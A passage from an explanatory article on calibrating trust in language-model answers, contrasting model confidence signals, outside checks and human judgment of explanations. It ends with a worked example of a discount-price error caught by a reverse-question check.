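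Yu and colleagues also say that the method transfers to new settings without fine-tuning. They keep the same probe but refit the correction on labelled answers from each new dataset, so a user would need such answers too.

Risk@90, their measure of selective answering, treats each confidence as a verdict of "right" or "wrong" and counts the mistaken verdicts. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.02 therefore counts as a success, and the fall in Risk@90 from 19.6% to 4.1% on HotpotQA doesn't show how many wrong answers a user would accept. The 4.1% can't be the error rate among the 90% of answers with the highest confidence, because about a quarter of the model's answers were wrong and no method could keep 90% of them with so few errors.

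Users of closed models can't train a probe on the model's hidden states. Yang and colleagues instead pass the question and answer through BERT, a small open model. They then train a classifier on a numerical representation of the text's meaning and patterns in BERT's hidden states. This method needs only one response, but the patterns describe how BERT processes the text, not how the original model produced it.

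### Why outside evidence counts for more

Several signals from one model can amount to a single piece of evidence. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, so the odds are 4 to 1. High agreement accompanies 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so observing it doubles the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. High verbal confidence has the same two rates. Treating it as independent evidence would double the odds again and raise the probability to 0.94, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. But if both signals are high on exactly the same answers, verbal confidence adds no information and the probability stays at 0.89.

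This is likely when a model has learned something false. The misconception can produce the same answer in every sample, make the model confident in that answer, and supply the premises of its reasoning. This may partly explain why confidence-weighted votes did no better than unweighted ones.

A check whose errors have different causes from the model's can add much more. Suppose a database confirms 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of the model's confidence. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 9.5, so odds of 8 to 1 become 76 to 1, a probability of 0.987. Calculators, measurements and original documents can also provide this kind of check. A second model is a weaker check, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong option. A web search is weaker if the pages repeat the same misconception or if the model searched only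 for supporting evidence.

People seem to check a model's reasoning against outside evidence. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who had to find errors in reasoning chains searched the web and compared steps with what they already knew. Several couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed approach partway through.

### How people judge explanations

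Most users read the explanation and decide whether it sounds right, rather than calculating a probability. To measure how well this works, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, mostly with explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Confidence computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

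Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]"). People did respond to the wording. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's token-based confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, which makes sense because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right.

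Reasoning chains can mislead people in the same way. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw a chain judged 64.5% of the answers to be correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. At that error rate, relying on an approved answer is justified only if the harm from a mistake is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of a correct answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions about tutoring. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance largely when the AI was wrong.

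Reading a model's analysis can still help overall. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis, although all but one of the models also did some harm. Someone who knows little about a subject can gain from following a better-informed model without being able to spot its mistakes.

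People notice some types of reasoning error more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one reasoning chain each, about a moral question with an image. People reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a planted contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail, but only 39.4% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Missing steps were the most common fault in chains that models wrote themselves. Model checkers were also weaker at detecting missing steps. When a prompt asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but also rejected half of the sound chains.

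Confident wording reduced the share of reasoning chains in which people reported an error, from 47.0% to 40.5%. These averages seem to include chains without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

A tidier layout may not make a model's reasoning easier to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out, but people found only 57.1% of the planted errors in it and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound chains. With a plain step-by-step chain, they found 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound chains. Each person judged each format only once in this test, so the percentages are based on few responses.

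### One answer taken through every check

Suppose a coat costs £84 after a 30% discount, and a shop assistant asks a model for the original price. The model writes: "30% of £84 is £25.20. £84 + £25.20 = £109.20."

The assistant could look up the price in the old catalogue, which takes five minutes and costs the shop £1.08 in wages. A wrong label costs the shop £10.80 on average. Relying on the answer instead saves £1.08 if it is correct and loses £10.80 − £1.08 = £9.72 if it is wrong. The loss is nine times the saving, so the threshold is 0.9.

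| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 |
| Agreement | £109.20 in 16 of 16 samples |
| Record on similar questions | 125 of 139 answers with scores this high were right |
| New ending after the first sentence | £109.20 again |
| Related question: what does a £109.20 coat cost with 30% off? | £76.44, not £84 |
| Steps | Correct arithmetic, but the first step takes 30% of the sale price instead of the original price |

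The stated confidence and the agreement are informative only to the extent that the record on similar questions links them to correct answers. That record gives a probability of 90%, plus or minus 5 points. The threshold is also 90%, so these signals can't settle the decision. The new ending adds no evidence, because it starts from the sentence that contains the mistake.

The shop can decide whether to rely on an answer by asking a related question. It asked a reverse question for each of the 139 answers in its audit, and 113 of the 116 answers that passed were right (97%), compared with only 12 of the 23 that failed (52%). That second sample is small, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 73%, is well below 90%. If 52% of the answers that fail are right, relying on one would lose the shop about £4 on average.

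The failed step explains the conflict, and the answer has no other support in the chain. The same misreading caused both failures, so the assistant shouldn't treat the failed step as independent evidence and lower the probability again. But the failed step does show that £109.20 is the wrong answer, not £76.44.

The assistant should therefore reject £109.20 and open the catalogue. It lists the coat at £120, and 30% off £120 is £84.
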